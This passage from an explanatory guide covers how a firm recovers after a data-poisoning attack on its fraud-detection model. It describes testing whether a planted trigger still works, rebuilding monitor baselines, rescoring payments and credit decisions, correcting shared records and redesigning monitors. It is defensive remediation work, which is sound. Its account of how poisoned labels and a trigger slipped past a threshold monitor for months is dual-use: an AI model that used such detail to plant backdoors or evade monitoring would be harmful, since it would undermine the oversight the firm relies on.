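- **A known trigger no longer works.** Testers add the trigger to known frauds and compare the result with a clean model. The comparison matters because a trigger can change some decisions by accident. In one of Lin's datasets, it "succeeded" 48% of the time on a model that had never seen it.

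The firm then uses the same staged release as for any new version, but moves the affected segment last.

### A new reference period

The monitor's reference period also needs correcting. If it still includes June, ten gift-card holds a day will look normal. The containment period is unsuitable as a reference too, because temporary limits and extra reviews changed what customers could do.

For inputs, the firm can use a period before January 20 that excludes the holiday season, when people buy more gift cards. For scores, it should run a sample of payments from that period through the repaired model. The sample must not include payments used in training, because models often score their own training records too confidently.

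This reference is temporary. If the repaired model takes over fully on July 15, its first 30 days end on August 13, and most labels from that period settle by October 12. The firm can then audit the period and adopt it as the new reference. It should keep the older reference as a fixed comparison and mark the poisoned months as unusable so that next June's seasonal comparison doesn't include poisoned data.

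### Correcting payment and laundering decisions

From April 1 to June 11, three affected versions of the model scored 7.2 million payments. The firm should rescore all of them with the repaired model and review those whose decisions change. It should use each payment's features as they stood at the time, correcting only the poisoned values. Otherwise the repaired model would use information that nobody had when the payment arrived.

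Suppose the June version approved 40 gift-card purchases a day that the repaired model would have held. Over 11 days, the firm would have 440 payments to review. At the usual fraud rate of 30%, about 130 would be frauds, and probably more because the attack targeted fraud. The firm should contact cardholders who haven't complained, refund confirmed victims and fix the labels before the next retraining. Payments that the model wrongly blocked are harder to correct, since the customer has probably paid another way. The firm can still remove any block on the customer's card or the merchant's account.

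In anti-money-laundering monitoring, rescoring should cover accounts that never produced an alert as well as cases that analysts closed, because a poisoned model may have kept a customer below the review threshold for months. An investigator who didn't handle the original case should review the reopened one. If the bank finds suspicious activity it missed, it may have to file a late report, and it may need to amend an earlier report that relied on false data.

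### Wrongly refused credit applicants

Rescoring a refused application with a clean model can show that the model would have approved it, but not that the applicant would have repaid. A person should review each refusal that the clean model would have approved, and the lender should offer those applicants a new decision, ideally on the terms available when they first applied. The lender should also refund any fees.

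US law doesn't generally require a lender to approve someone it refused because of a faulty model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give or offer specific reasons for a refusal, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. The reasons must describe what the lender actually considered, so a notice may have accurately described a poisoned model's decision even though the decision was wrong. If the notice was wrong because of an inadvertent error, the lender must correct it as soon as possible. If the refusals fell on a legally protected group, the lender may also face a discrimination claim.

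In the EU, data protection law lets people contest important decisions made solely by automated means and ask for a human to review them. New consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 20, 2026, add a right to request a review of automated credit assessments. Applicants mostly have to invoke these rights themselves, but someone refused credit by a poisoned model has no reason to suspect the poisoning, so the lender should contact the affected applicants.

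### Data shared with other firms

False labels may also have reached credit bureaus, fraud databases and partners in a shared model. In the United States, a lender that regularly reports to credit bureaus must promptly correct information it finds to be inaccurate. EU data protection law requires a firm that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

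Closed merchant accounts need particular attention because card processors check a Mastercard list called MATCH before they accept a merchant, and entries normally stay on it for five years. An honest merchant that lost its account because of false disputes could be unable to take cards anywhere. The firm should keep a record of what it sent to whom, ask each recipient to confirm the correction, and check a sample a month later.

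### Changing the monitors and thresholds

The firm should add a confirmed attack, its first real test case, to its replay tests and find out which signal changed first. At the invented firm, the twelve merchants' shared devices were visible in March, almost three months before the alert, but gift-card holds could not have fallen until June. A new monitor for groups of linked merchants would therefore help more than a lower threshold for gift-card holds.

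The case also changes how seriously the firm should take its next alert. Earlier, the invented firm guessed that the chance of poisoning in any month was 0.1%, which made the probability of an attack after an alert about 0.4%. One confirmed case in 60 months suggests a monthly chance of about 1.7%. With the same monitor, the probability after an alert becomes

(0.017 × 0.8) / (0.017 × 0.8 + 0.983 × 0.2) ≈ 6%

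That is above the 3% at which a full investigation was worth its cost. But the estimate rests on a single case, so the true monthly chance could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%. The firm could investigate every alert fully for a year and then recalculate.

The firm has less reason to lower its thresholds everywhere, because the earlier cost comparison already assumed one attack a year, far more than one in five years. It should change a threshold only if the replay shows that the new value would have caught this attack, or similar ones in other segments, without producing more false alerts than its team can handle.
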